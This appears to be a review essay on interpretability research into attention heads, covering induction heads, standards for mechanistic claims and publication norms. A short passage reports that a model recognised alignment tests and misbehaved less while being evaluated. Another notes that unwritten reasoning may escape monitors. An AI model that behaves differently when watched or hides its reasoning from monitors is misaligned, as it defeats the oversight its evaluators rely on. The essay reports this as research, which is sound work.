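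At some point in training, 12 of the ordinary model's 128 heads reached a prefix-matching score above 80%, compared with one in the modified model. Yet the models did about equally well on 34 tasks that require new answers, with average accuracies of 20.6% for the ordinary model and 19.5% for the modified one. When Şahin and colleagues ensured that the examples never contained the right answer, the modified model did better, with 22.1% against 15.1%. Function-vector heads still developed in the modified model.

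A sudden rise in strong induction heads is therefore not necessary for learning such tasks. Weaker induction might still help, since the modified model retained some of it. The main results come from one training run per model, and accuracy was low on many tasks. However, a comparison of models with 2.8 billion parameters showed similar trends.

The experiment also weakens the argument from timing. The modified model's token-loss difference got worse during training, but at positions where copying could not help, it was at least as good as the ordinary model's. The token-loss difference mainly reflects copying, so its jump when copying heads form is not surprising.

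### Recognising a task and learning it

Few-shot accuracy combines different abilities as well. To classify film reviews, a model must recognise that the answer should be "positive" or "negative", and it must learn from the examples which reviews get which label. Yang, Cho and Inoue (2025), in *Localizing Task Recognition and Task Learning in In-Context Learning*, a paper for a 2026 conference, looked for separate heads behind these two abilities. They gave each head two scores:

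recognition = length of the part of the head's output that lies in the space spanned by the label directions
learning = average push towards the right label over the wrong ones / recognition

When the researchers removed the top 3% of recognition heads from Llama 3 8B, the share of answers that were valid labels fell from nearly 100% to about 20%. Removing the top learning heads reduced accuracy by about 30%, but most answers were still valid labels. The researchers then scrambled the letters in the example texts, which made it impossible to learn what the labels meant. Removing learning heads now made little difference, while removing recognition heads still greatly impaired performance.

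Induction heads overlapped mainly with recognition heads, and removing either kind had a similar effect. Yang and colleagues conclude that induction heads contribute mostly by helping the model recognise the possible labels. This can't fully explain the results of Crosbie and Shutova, who compared only the probabilities of the allowed labels. A model that no longer recognised the set of labels could still have scored well on their test by giving the right label a higher probability than the wrong one. So induction heads must also help the model choose between labels in the "Foo" and "Bar" task.

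In *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, Gao and Gao (2026) describe how models make this choice. They gave prompts to three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters each. In these prompts a label follows each sentence, for example "bar" after complaints and "foo" after compliments. About twenty heads in the middle layers write the class of each sentence into the residual stream at its label. When the model reaches a new sentence, about ninety later heads, which they call readers, match its class against the stored classes and copy the labels of those that match. This is the induction circuit with a class in place of the preceding token, so it is very close to the looser rule that Olsson and colleagues proposed.

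In one of the models, removing 20 readers lowered the log-ratio of the right label's probability to the wrong label's by 0.74, while removing 20 random heads changed it by only 0.02. No single reader accounted for more than 0.09. Another group of heads suppresses the most recent label, and removing 24 of them nearly tripled the model's preference for the right label.

Opposing heads like these make it harder to interpret the ablation of a whole group. Wang (2026), in *Function-Vector Heads Are Two Populations*, studied candidate function-vector heads on tasks with a hidden rule. In one case in Pythia-410M, removing the heads that support the right answer lowered the same kind of log-ratio by 0.25, removing the heads that oppose it raised the log-ratio by 0.29, and removing both groups together had almost no effect. Induction heads may also include both kinds, because two of the ten heads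 with the highest prefix-matching scores in Şahin and colleagues' ordinary model suppressed the token to be copied. Yin and Steinhardt ranked induction heads by attention alone, so the small effect of removing them could be partly due to heads cancelling each other out.

### Which of the original claims stand?

The claim about small attention-only models still holds when in-context learning is measured by the 2022 score, though Redwood's test of a two-layer model showed that its induction heads use more information than the standard account describes. The evidence that induction heads contribute to in-context learning in large models is stronger than it was in 2022, because ablating them has affected both the token-loss difference and performance on some few-shot tasks.

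No one has shown that induction heads account for most in-context learning when it is measured by the token-loss difference. They affect this measure more than function-vector heads do, but they could still account for less than half of it, and no one has measured their share in a large model. For few-shot learning, the evidence suggests that induction heads do not account for most of it, at least for heads that meet the 2022 definition and tasks whose answers are not in the prompt.

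The looser matching rule has better support. Gao and Gao provide good evidence that models use a version of it to choose between arbitrary labels. But they selected the reader heads for attending to labels of the matching class, not for copying repeated random tokens. A model could therefore use the looser rule without relying on the heads that Olsson and colleagues counted as induction heads.

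## What should a claim about a mechanism report?

Olsson and colleagues graded their own evidence on induction heads, so readers could see which of their claims about large models rested on correlation. Four proposals from 2026 would make such reporting routine. Their requirements differ because each proposal addresses a different way a good result can support a bad claim.

### Assumptions behind a causal claim

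*Position* (Lin and Liu, 2026) asks authors to disclose their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold for a measurement to support a particular causal conclusion. Suppose a researcher removes head H, sees the logit of the correct name fall by 1, and concludes that H normally contributes 1. This follows only if no other head compensates for the removal. If a later head adds 2 when H is absent, H normally contributes 3. Testing another 10,000 prompts would make the estimate of 1 more precise but wouldn't correct the mistake. Removing H again while holding the later heads at their normal values would reveal it, because the logit would then fall by 3.

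Lin and Liu call this assumption pathway exclusivity, meaning that the intervention does not activate a parallel route. For patching, they add circuit completeness (the chosen components account for every causal route) and metric sufficiency (the measured quantity reflects the behaviour). An author who makes a causal claim should say so in the abstract, name the strategy that supports it, and list the assumptions in a numbered section with reasons to believe each one. For each core assumption, the author should discuss what happens to the claim if it fails, and should also test it, show how the conclusions change if it is violated, or state what finding would count against it.

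They object to offering a validation score, such as faithfulness, as proof of a cause. They take econometrics as their example, where stating assumptions has given critics something specific to challenge, though it has not ended disputes about causes.

### The audit of ten papers

To show that the problem is widespread, Lin and Liu audited ten papers on circuits, patching, sparse autoencoders, causal abstraction and probing (training a simple classifier to read information from activations). They chose well-known work, including the "John and Mary" study and the paper by Makelov, Lange and Nanda on unused routes. One coder searched each paper and recorded the evidence for each judgement. Eight abstracts implied a causal claim and two made one explicitly, but none named the assumptions behind it. The other results were:

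| What the coder looked for | Yes | Partly | No |
|---|---|---|---|
| A section on identification assumptions | 0 | 6 | 4 |
| A test that could falsify the claim | 0 | 3 | 7 |
| A validation score used as causal support, without separate assumptions | 5 | 3 | 2 |

In the last row, the two papers that avoided the problem were both mainly about how such tests fail.

Ten hand-picked papers can't show how common a practice is, as Lin and Liu acknowledge. Some of the coding also looks too harsh. The "John and Mary" study is coded as having no test that could falsify its claim, yet it directly tested whether the circuit was complete, though not under that name, and reported that the circuit failed the hardest version of the test. The audit is better evidence that authors don't gather their assumptions in one place than that they never test them.

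Lin and Liu then had two people code 30 papers, and again found no dedicated section in any of them. But the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which would rarely reveal whether the main text has such a section. They agreed in 57% of cases on whether a paper disclosed its assumptions, with a Cohen's kappa of 0.26 (0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement). Depending on how the researchers settled disagreements, 19 or 26 papers reported a validation score in place of assumptions. Lin and Liu take the low agreement as a sign that papers are unclear, but an unclear rubric or too little text would also lower agreement.

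In a pilot study, Joshi and colleagues used a finer unit of analysis, the individual claim. They had language models compare the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the strength of the methods behind them. A check of 43 claims against the original papers found that the models' coding needed correction for 16%, so automated coding of this kind still needs human review.

### A control without the variable

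Even a causal effect may have nothing to do with the thing a researcher names. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, asks authors to pair every favourable statistic with a control that goes through the same procedure but carries no information about the variable in the claim. The evidence is the excess over the control:

specificity = effect of the proposed variable − effect of the matched control

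Authors must also fix the decision rule before seeing the test data, and report any respects in which the control doesn't match.

Eftekharizadeh tested this standard on models' explanations of their own answers. Each multiple-choice question came with a sentence saying that an expert favoured a particular wrong option. In three models, this cue raised the rate of choosing that option by 64 to 68 percentage points, but the models rarely mentioned the expert when asked why they had chosen it. Eftekharizadeh investigated whether the computation behind the explanation still used the cue.

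In Llama-3.2-3B, Eftekharizadeh found directions in the residual stream that identified the cued option almost perfectly (R² of 0.95). Erasing them shifted the start of the explanation only 0.28% as much as actually changing the cue would. This effect was statistically clear and larger than the effect of random directions that matched the usual spread of activations. But directions fitted in the same way to scrambled labels produced 61–76% of the effect. The claim failed because the rule required this control to reproduce less than half, although a researcher who had used only the random directions would have accepted it.

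In a simpler case, activations from the answering pass were patched into the explaining pass. Activations from a run with the original cue moved the output by 0.194, and those from a run with a different cue moved it by 0.189. Nearly all of the effect therefore came from inserting activations from another pass, regardless of the cue.

A fourth model, Llama-3.2-1B, passed on one of two interventions. However, the edits along the cue directions were about three times as large as those in one control and twelve times as large as those in the other, which could explain the difference. Eftekharizadeh reported both facts and left the rule unchanged. The rule also required the control's effect to stay within 10% of the effect of actually changing the cue, but this was a weak test because the limit was more than 30 times the largest cue effect in the study. Failing this standard means only "not established",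 because the model might use the cue through an untested route.

Two related proposals emphasize commitments made in advance. *Polymorphism Is Rotation* (2026) recommends numerical thresholds, so that a researcher can't quietly weaken the claim "this head is an induction head" after a poor result. In *A Statistical Framework for Mechanistic Claims in Neural Networks*, Bugaud proposes that researchers register a prediction before generating the test data, then check it blind on models they have not studied.

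### Grading the whole body of evidence

The project Mechanistic Validity is a response to the habit of treating one high score as proof that "component C implements computation T in model M". It grades a claim by its weakest important kind of evidence. In Mechanistic Validity's *Verdicts*, the five grades are cumulative:

| Verdict | Main evidence required |
|---|---|
| Proposed | A defined claim, a measurement and a prediction that could fail |
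| Causally suggestive | Removing the component does more damage than removing random ones |
| Mechanistically supported | The component is also sufficient, affects this behaviour far more than others, and gives consistent results |
| Triangulated | Methods with different assumptions agree, and the result holds on new prompts or another model size |
| Validated | A complete account within stated limits, including a new quantitative prediction that came true |

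A claim can also be "underdetermined", if the evidence fits several accounts equally well, or "disconfirmed". Besides the grade, authors must list the criteria they have met, those still open, what experiment would raise the grade and what they have not tested. Mechanistic Validity's *The Mechanistic Interpretability Lens* also requires separate evidence that a head is in a circuit and that it has a particular role there, such as name mover.

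*Necessary, Decodable, and Reversible, Yet Not Transferable* (Quirke, 2026) supports keeping these kinds of evidence separate. In Qwen2.5-7B, removing five heads damaged calculations with clock times much more than other tasks. Restoring the leading head's activations on the prompt repaired 82% of the damage. If that head carried the instruction "add", moving its activation from an addition prompt into a subtraction prompt should make the model add. The move raised the log-probability of the addition answer by 1.21, but a control activation from a prompt that asked for the same computation as the target raised the corresponding score by 1.34. Quirke found no clean transfer in any of the roughly eight combinations of model and task that received the full test. A head can still do a real job without carrying an instruction that works elsewhere, so not every claim about a head needs a transfer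 test.

Mechanistic Validity has applied its grading scheme to 13 published claims, but its pages give inconsistent results. *Case Study*, its review of copy suppression, rates that claim "causally suggestive", while *Verdict Tier 3* rates it one grade higher. *Case Studies* calls an account of modular addition in a toy model "validated", but *The Five Validity Types* says no published paper has reached that grade. It also ranks "triangulated" below "mechanistically supported". Until independent graders agree, the list of open criteria is more useful than the grade.

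### Review that continues after publication

Lan and colleagues worry that once a paper is out, failed replications, small corrections and useful objections end up in forum comments and chat servers, where later readers may never find them. They cite the dispute over group multiplication as a reason to keep reviewing papers after publication.

They propose a shared platform where researchers post such results and debate guidelines, each backed by experiments. Researchers would link each claim to the specific plots, experiments and assumptions it depends on. If any of these proved wrong, the platform would warn people who follow the claim. The guidelines would stay open to revision and set only minimum requirements, such as testing a method on a model with randomised weights.

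The platform has no users yet, so nobody knows whether it would catch more errors than existing reviews do. Lan and colleagues tried a small tool in which a language model checks a written explanation against ten criteria. A toy account of the "John and Mary" circuit met eight of them, but lacked results from several random seeds and a check on how the pruning procedure had broken ties.

### "Head H mainly copies names"

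The most demanding parts of these proposals can be combined into a short report. The head and all the numbers here are invented.

| Item | Minimum report |
|---|---|
| Claim | In model M, most of H's direct effect on the next-token prediction comes from raising the logit of a name it attends to. The claim is causal and excludes effects through later components. |
| Distribution | English web text from the training data, not selected for names |
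| Sample | One random position from each of 5,000 documents that played no part in forming the hypothesis |
| Baseline | H's average output, with effects measured by KL divergence |
| Share explained | Name copying alone preserves 72% of the effect (95% interval: 69–75%). |
| Controls | Copying an equally frequent random set of words preserves 9%. Name copying preserves at most 41% for any other head in the layer. |
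| Assumption tested | The average is a fair stand-in for H contributing nothing specific. With H's output from another text as the baseline, the share is 66%. |
| Rival: H copies any capitalised word | H raises the logit of an attended name by 2.3 on average, and that of other attended capitalised words by 0.1. |
| Rival: H favours names in general | H raises the logits of names it does not attend to by 0.2. |
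| Known exceptions | In 31 of the 50 worst failures, H copies a place name. |
| Not explained | Why H chooses one name when the text contains several |
| Prediction that could fail | Set in advance: with 300 rare names in new sentences, H will raise the attended name's logit more than any other name's at least 80% of the time. Result: 264 of 300, or 88%. |

Each word of the original sentence depends on different rows. "Mainly" depends on the share explained. If the second baseline had given 35%, the claim should have been that copying names is one of H's roles, or its largest known role if no other known role explained nearly as much. "Names" depends on the comparison with other capitalised words. If H raised "Monday" as much as "Mary", the description would be too narrow. "Copies" depends on the comparison with names that H does not attend to.

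Repeating the procedure with a random set of words instead of names applies Eftekharizadeh's idea to a head. The comparison with other heads follows the copy-suppression study. The report leaves out some of the requirements in Mechanistic Validity, such as evidence from a second family of models, because the sentence concerns one head in one model.

### Objections and replies

The most practical objection is the amount of work required. A large model has thousands of heads, and the table describes several experiments on one of them. Lan and colleagues accept that checking earns researchers little prestige, and hope that public records of reviews and partial contributions would help. They respond to the related worry about stifling creativity by saying that every guideline should be minimal and justified, and that the community should remove arbitrary ones. Lin and Liu note that their protocol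 applies only to causal claims, so authors can avoid it by describing what they saw. This division seems reasonable, because stating an assumption takes a paragraph, and an author who lacks the resources to test it can still make a weaker claim.

Authors may also fill in the form without thinking. Lin and Liu concede that assumption sections could become boilerplate and want reviewers to tell real tests from routine wording. Mechanistic Validity's sample verdict on the three name movers in GPT-2 Small shows that this can be hard. The form looks complete, but it lists the heads as necessary and sufficient, with 87% recovery. The 87% was the entire circuit's score, and removing these three heads hardly lowered the logit gap.

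The same heads illustrate the objection that standards are premature while researchers disagree about the right units. If higher grades require evidence of necessity, a head with good backups can remain at "proposed" even though it normally supplies the answer. So can a function spread over several heads if researchers test them one at a time. Lan and colleagues reply that early drafts would expose such disagreements, and that general methods such as patching will outlast particular techniques. Lin and Liu reply that interventions rest on assumptions whether or not researchers state them. Lin and Liu's reply is a good argument for disclosure, which applies to any unit, but it doesn't justify fixed grades for single components.

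Finally, an auditor who relies on what a paper says may reward careful wording over careful experiments, or misread a headline number. Mechanistic Validity treats the 76.9% for copy suppression as the share of cases in a "curated" set of prompts, when it is a share of the head's effect on ordinary web text. In Lan and colleagues' fuller procedure, auditors would also obtain the exact model and code, rerun some experiments with new seeds and prompts, and try other metrics. In their hypothetical example, a study of a medical model passes every check until the auditors replace the probability of "urgent" with a logit difference, and several supposedly important components turn out to have little or no effect. The example shows what such an audit could catch, but not how often it would do so or how much work it would take.

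## When should researchers publish, and when should they debate methods?

An audit as thorough as the one Lan and colleagues describe could take longer than the original study, so researchers who work on attention heads have to decide how much to check a result before sharing it. They also have to decide when to stop producing results and debate what would count as a good one.

### Publish early and label the evidence

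When Olsson and colleagues published their argument about induction heads in 2022, their evidence for large models was mostly correlational, and they labeled it that way. Their claims were specific enough for other groups to test. By 2025, researchers had ablated induction heads in larger models and trained a model in a way that gave little reward for copying. Both experiments changed how much readers should trust the original claims, and both would probably have come later if Olsson and colleagues had waited for conclusive evidence.

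Anthropic's interpretability team has since regularly released unfinished work. In their April 2025 update on attention, Jermyn and colleagues asked readers to treat the results like a colleague's remarks at a lab meeting rather than a mature paper. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) repeated the request in June and explained that some items were minor points unlikely to become papers.

Researchers can report failures in this format. Jermyn and colleagues reported that their replacement for an attention layer had too many design choices and no clear metric for comparing them. Knowing this would help anyone planning to build something similar. They also proposed explaining attention patterns by training one encoder on a head's queries and another on its keys, and letting each query feature interact only with the key feature of the same number. They had barely tested this plan. The method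 Kamath and colleagues published later that year instead lets any query feature pair with any key feature.

Labels describing the strength of evidence help only the readers who see them. The opening summary of the April 2025 update reports "significant evidence" of attention superposition, but further down Jermyn and colleagues call their main experiment on the subject a "moderate update". Someone who quoted only the summary would pass on the stronger claim.

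### Settle the methods first

The case for settling methods first starts from the fact that interpretability has no benchmark for testing whether an account of a head is true. Even the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark ranks methods by a procedure that its developers had to choose. In most of machine learning, researchers can test a new model on a public benchmark, where a bad idea usually gets a low score. Weak statistics do less harm there because the benchmark will expose many of the researchers' mistakes.

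Researchers can test a method on networks whose algorithm they already know. But a network trained in the usual way may not have learned the algorithm they expected, and a network forced to use a particular algorithm may not resemble anything that ordinary training produces. These tests can expose a bad method, but a good score is weaker evidence that the method works on a real language model.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025) compares interpretability research with a famous 2009 neuroscience study in which researchers put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people in social situations. The standard analysis found places in the salmon's brain whose activity seemed to predict the emotional content of the pictures, because it tested many places without correcting for the number of tests. Similarly, a researcher who tests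 all 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small for some role at the 5% level should expect about seven to pass even if none has that role.

Méloux and colleagues want researchers not only to correct for many tests but also to treat an explanation as something they estimate from data, like a parameter in a statistical model, with the interpretability method as the estimator. A finding would then need a stated margin of uncertainty and a comparison with a meaningful alternative account of the computation. They also want researchers to ask whether the data could single out one explanation, and they suspect that neglecting this question is part of the reason for the field's false discoveries.

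The dead salmon study is also a reason to keep publishing experiments while methods are debated. Neuroscientists kept publishing while they disagreed about statistics, and an inexpensive demonstration helped change their habits. Published results have advanced the debate about methods in interpretability too. For example, autoencoders produced easily described features even on models with random weights, and some patches worked through a route the model doesn't normally use.

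### Let practical tasks decide

Google DeepMind's interpretability team has moved away from trying to fully reverse-engineer networks. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (Nanda, Engels and colleagues, 2025) explains that the team now chooses a problem that matters for the safety of advanced AI, finds a task on today's models that stands in for it, and tries the simplest methods first.

Their experience with sparse autoencoders (SAEs) was one reason. The team spent much of 2024 on them and judged them mainly by how well a small number of active features could reconstruct a model's activations. The scores improved, but the error was still well above zero, and it was unclear what reducing it meant. Nanda and colleagues say they learned far more from tasks. For example, they had predicted that a classifier built on a few SAE features would cope better with unfamiliar kinds of data, which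 turned out to be mostly false. The autoencoders were more useful for discovering things nobody had thought to look for.

Their main example comes from Anthropic. Before the release of Claude Sonnet 4.5, the rate of misbehaviour on some existing alignment tests fell to 0% because the model had become much better at recognising tests. When researchers subtracted a direction associated with this awareness from the model's activations, the rate rose to about 8%. The best direction came from a single pair of contrasting prompts, and sparse autoencoders did no better.

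Nanda and colleagues also accept a falsifiable prediction as a task when the aim is to understand something, such as an attention head. The "John and Mary" circuit had already passed a test of this kind, when repeating the right name disrupted GPT-2 Small's predictions as the circuit implied it would.

However, success on a practical task doesn't require a correct explanation. Nanda and colleagues point out that the researchers who studied Sonnet 4.5 had a very incomplete understanding of what was happening inside it. Boosting L10H7 and another head in GPT-2 Small produced more true answers, even though the heads also suppress true statements. Usefulness is a good reason to study one head before another, but it's weak evidence about what the head does unless rival accounts predict different results on the task.

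Anthropic's own team announced a similar change a year later. In *Interpretability team priorities update*, Lindsey (2026) writes that the team used to focus mainly on fully understanding networks' mechanisms and now gives more weight to work that could help safety immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down, so monitors that read only the written reasoning may miss more. Another is the need to investigate why models have misbehaved. Much of the detailed research on attention heads came from this team, so the change will probably affect how much of it continues.

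*An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability*, written by an OpenAI researcher in a personal capacity, defends the older goal of full understanding. The author compares this to using a debugger, which can reveal several wrong assumptions at once, whereas printing a few values at a time gives only hints. Someone who knows why a safety method works is also more likely to notice when it is about to fail on a new kind of model.

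The author also thinks that this goal allows good measurements of progress. Researchers could replace a model's activations with ones simulated from their written explanations, or apply causal scrubbing to a proposed circuit, and see how much of the model's performance remains. On the strictest tests the author can think of, every existing method scores zero, so researchers use weaker ones and can make them stricter over time. But few people want to write a paper whose results look no more impressive than older ones, even if they passed a harder test, so the author proposes that the field value rigour more.

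The author cites work on models trained to have very few connections as evidence of progress. In these models, about half a dozen neurons and attention channels (single dimensions within a head) can explain behaviours roughly as complex as name completion, for which the GPT-2 circuit uses 26 heads of 64 channels each. The new circuits also still work when researchers replace everything outside them with averages from the whole training distribution. But these are new models built to be easy to interpret, so the comparison doesn't show that anyone could find such a small circuit in GPT-2.

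A commenter on *An Ambitious Vision for Interpretability* objected that full understanding is unattainable, because answering even one question about a model with certainty would require showing that no hidden structure elsewhere in the model overturns the answer. Approximate answers are also hard to obtain, because of self-repair and heads that work against a behaviour. The commenter still liked most of the ambitious projects and wanted them to continue. Nanda and colleagues also say that ambitious reverse-engineering should not stop, so the disagreement is mostly about where the next researcher should work.

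### Is the field too young for fixed standards?

The philosopher of science Thomas Kuhn called a field pre-paradigmatic when its members don't yet share a set of problems, methods and standards. Olah and Jermyn assume in their defence of qualitative research that interpretability is at roughly this stage. If so, a benchmark could do harm by leading researchers to study the wrong unit. For example, a benchmark that scored explanations of single heads would reward work on single heads even if the natural units turned out to be spread over several.

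In a field without shared tests, a newcomer with an unfashionable idea can't win attention by beating a benchmark, while people will read whatever a famous laboratory releases. A field can also stay at this early stage for a long time. Noam Chomsky presented his Minimalist approach to linguistics as a "program" in 1995, and linguists joke that it is still only a program. A small team can build a benchmark in a few months, and the field can drop it when the questions change.

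Potts (2025), in *Assessing skeptical views of interpretability research*, wants some of both. He would like the field to continue in its "creative, chaotic way", with careful theory alongside wild experiments. To persuade sceptics, he also recommends deeper theory, analyses of phenomena that people care about, and more concrete improvements to models. He was hopeful about safety in the long run but could not yet point to a success. When a version of GPT-4o became extremely sycophantic in 2025, people noticed the problem from the model's behaviour and, as far as the public knows, did not need circuit analysis to fix it.

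A dispute from October 2026 concerns some of the field's founding examples. *Zoom In*, the 2020 paper on image models, showed a neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and a circuit in which a car feature seemed to spread over neurons for dogs. Cammarata, in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, now argues that he and his co-authors misread this evidence. In his view, no later neuron uses that combination of dog neurons, so the network was not storing a car feature there. He adds that this was the only such circuit they showed and that he knows of no other in print. According to *Media Monitor* (2026), which summarizes an MIT Technology Review article, he thinks the cat-and-car neuron responds to a V shape common to both.

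Cammarata calls his essay informal and a working hypothesis, but one researcher called it a major moment in scientific history, according to *Media Monitor*. Potts thought it was little more than a hunch. Jacob Hilton, from the Alignment Research Center, estimated that less than 0.01% of a leading model's workings are understood by anyone. Some early reviewers felt unanchored when a draft left out the estimate of how many neurons have one main job. In the published essay, Cammarata puts it at roughly 90% for one language model and warns that the figure depends on where the thresholds are set.

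A formal paper, *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis* (Tigges, Kowal and colleagues, 2026), followed on 10 November. It compares neurons with random directions, the control that had made neurons look unremarkable in the BERT study. It also tests written descriptions of neurons by using them to predict when the neurons are active. Readers needed experiments like these to check the essay, though they could argue about it without them. Neither the essay nor the paper settles what the units of attention are, since a head can do several unrelated jobs without superposition.

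The field is young, which is a good reason not to declare heads, features or neurons the official unit, but it doesn't justify skipping controls. Researchers can compare any proposed unit with a random one before they agree on which units are right.

### What each format checks

Where researchers publish affects who checks a claim and what kind of work gets rewarded:

| Format | Who checks what | What it rewards |
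|---|---|---|
| Peer-reviewed paper | A few reviewers judge whether the reported experiments support the argument, usually without rerunning them | A complete, new result |
| Informal note | Colleagues may comment before release, and readers know that the conclusions may change | Speed and openness about failures |
| Forum thread | Anyone can question the reasoning, and the author can reply on the same page | A clear position and quick answers |
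| Replication | Another team reruns the experiment, often with other prompts or models | Accuracy, though with little prestige |

Peer review didn't prevent two teams from publishing conflicting accounts of how a small network multiplies permutations. Reviewers who only read a paper can miss problems that appear as soon as someone works with the data. Campregher and colleagues, for example, reproduced the experiment on false statements and found that many of its prompts revealed the true answer.

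*Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?*, a forum post, ranks formats for sharing research by audience, from a private document for a few trusted colleagues to a post on an AI safety forum, a public preprint and finally a conference paper. A conference paper brings the most academic credit, while universities rarely count a blog post as research. An academic who needs publications therefore has a reason to turn a useful objection into a paper or leave it unwritten. But the post also points out that people explain their work better and check it more carefully when they know strangers will read it.

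The best format depends on what is most likely to be wrong. An informal note is enough to report that a method failed. A discussion thread suits a disputed definition, because readers can ask what the author means and get an answer the same day. If other researchers will build on a claim about a head, the most valuable check is a replication with new prompts, even if the original paper passed review.

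### When to argue and when to run the experiment

None of these researchers gives a general rule for when to stop arguing, but their disputes suggest one. If the two sides can name in advance a result that would change someone's mind, they should run the experiment. If they disagree about which result would count, they should settle that first, because otherwise each side can explain away the result.

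Suppose two researchers disagree about whether a head mainly copies names. One expects name copying to preserve at least 60% of the head's effect on ordinary text, and the other expects less than 30%. They should measure it. Now suppose the first researcher means a percentage of the head's effect, while the second means a percentage of the occasions on which it acts. Both could be right about the same head, so they'll save time by choosing a definition before they collect data.

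When Redwood's researchers tested the textbook account of induction, they described the experiment to some of the researchers who wrote the 2022 induction-head paper and asked them to guess how much of the loss it would recover. This was useful because the guesses were roughly right, which showed that both groups already expected the textbook account to leave out a great deal. The score of 35% therefore revealed no disagreement between them. The experiment was still worth running because its failures pointed to better hypotheses. If the guesses had been 90%, the same score would have exposed a disagreement about how the heads work.

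Asking people to guess a score takes a few minutes, and they have to guess before they see it because almost any score can seem unsurprising afterward. But a good guess doesn't settle how high a score has to be for an explanation to count as mostly right, and more causal scrubbing could not have settled that either.

The rule fits several disputes about heads. The selective and general suppression hypotheses made opposite predictions about L10H7 on prompts with true statements, so an experiment was the quickest way to decide between them. Some researchers accept a statistical advantage for features that span heads as evidence of attention superposition, while others want a worked example. Training another transcoder won't settle that disagreement, because they first need to agree on what an example would look like.

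Debates about definitions need a time limit. Nanda and colleagues allow about two weeks for open-ended exploration before they look for a task to validate it, and a similar limit would suit these debates. If the sides still disagree, they can report results under both definitions. Yin and Steinhardt did this for in-context learning and found that which type of head mattered more depended on the definition.

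The rule applies to disputes, and much good research doesn't start with one. Nobody had a rival theory of the line-width head when Luger and colleagues began to browse its attention. Exploratory researchers can start without naming a decisive result, as long as they don't later present their findings as a test that the idea passed.

### Should some results stay private?

A correct result can still be risky to publish if it speeds up work on more powerful AI more than work on making AI safe. *Should we publish mechanistic interpretability research?* reports that two papers on improving model capabilities cited the work on induction heads as a core motivation. Potts also says that induction heads led to better models of another type, but he counts this as a success for interpretability. The facts are much the same, but the judgements differ because the first is about the speed of AI progress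 and the second is about the usefulness of the field.

The post recommends that researchers first show work with a high potential for misuse to a few trusted people, and publish the rest widely. It advises caution because nobody can withdraw an idea once it is on the internet. Developers might also train models against published tests for deception, which would make the tests less informative.

Several contributors to the post doubted that secrecy should be the main safeguard. Stephen Casper thought it may often be better not to do work that is too risky to publish. Neel Nanda made a similar point and worried that newcomers would become too anxious to publish anything. Another contributor expected the danger to grow as interpretability improved, and wanted researchers to prepare ways of sharing sensitive results confidentially.

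The decision to publish is easy for most work on attention heads. According to the post, a paper that reports one more circuit carries very low risk, and such papers gain a lot from outside checks. The decision is harder for a general discovery about how transformers learn, partly because the researchers may not recognise its other uses until someone else has built on it.
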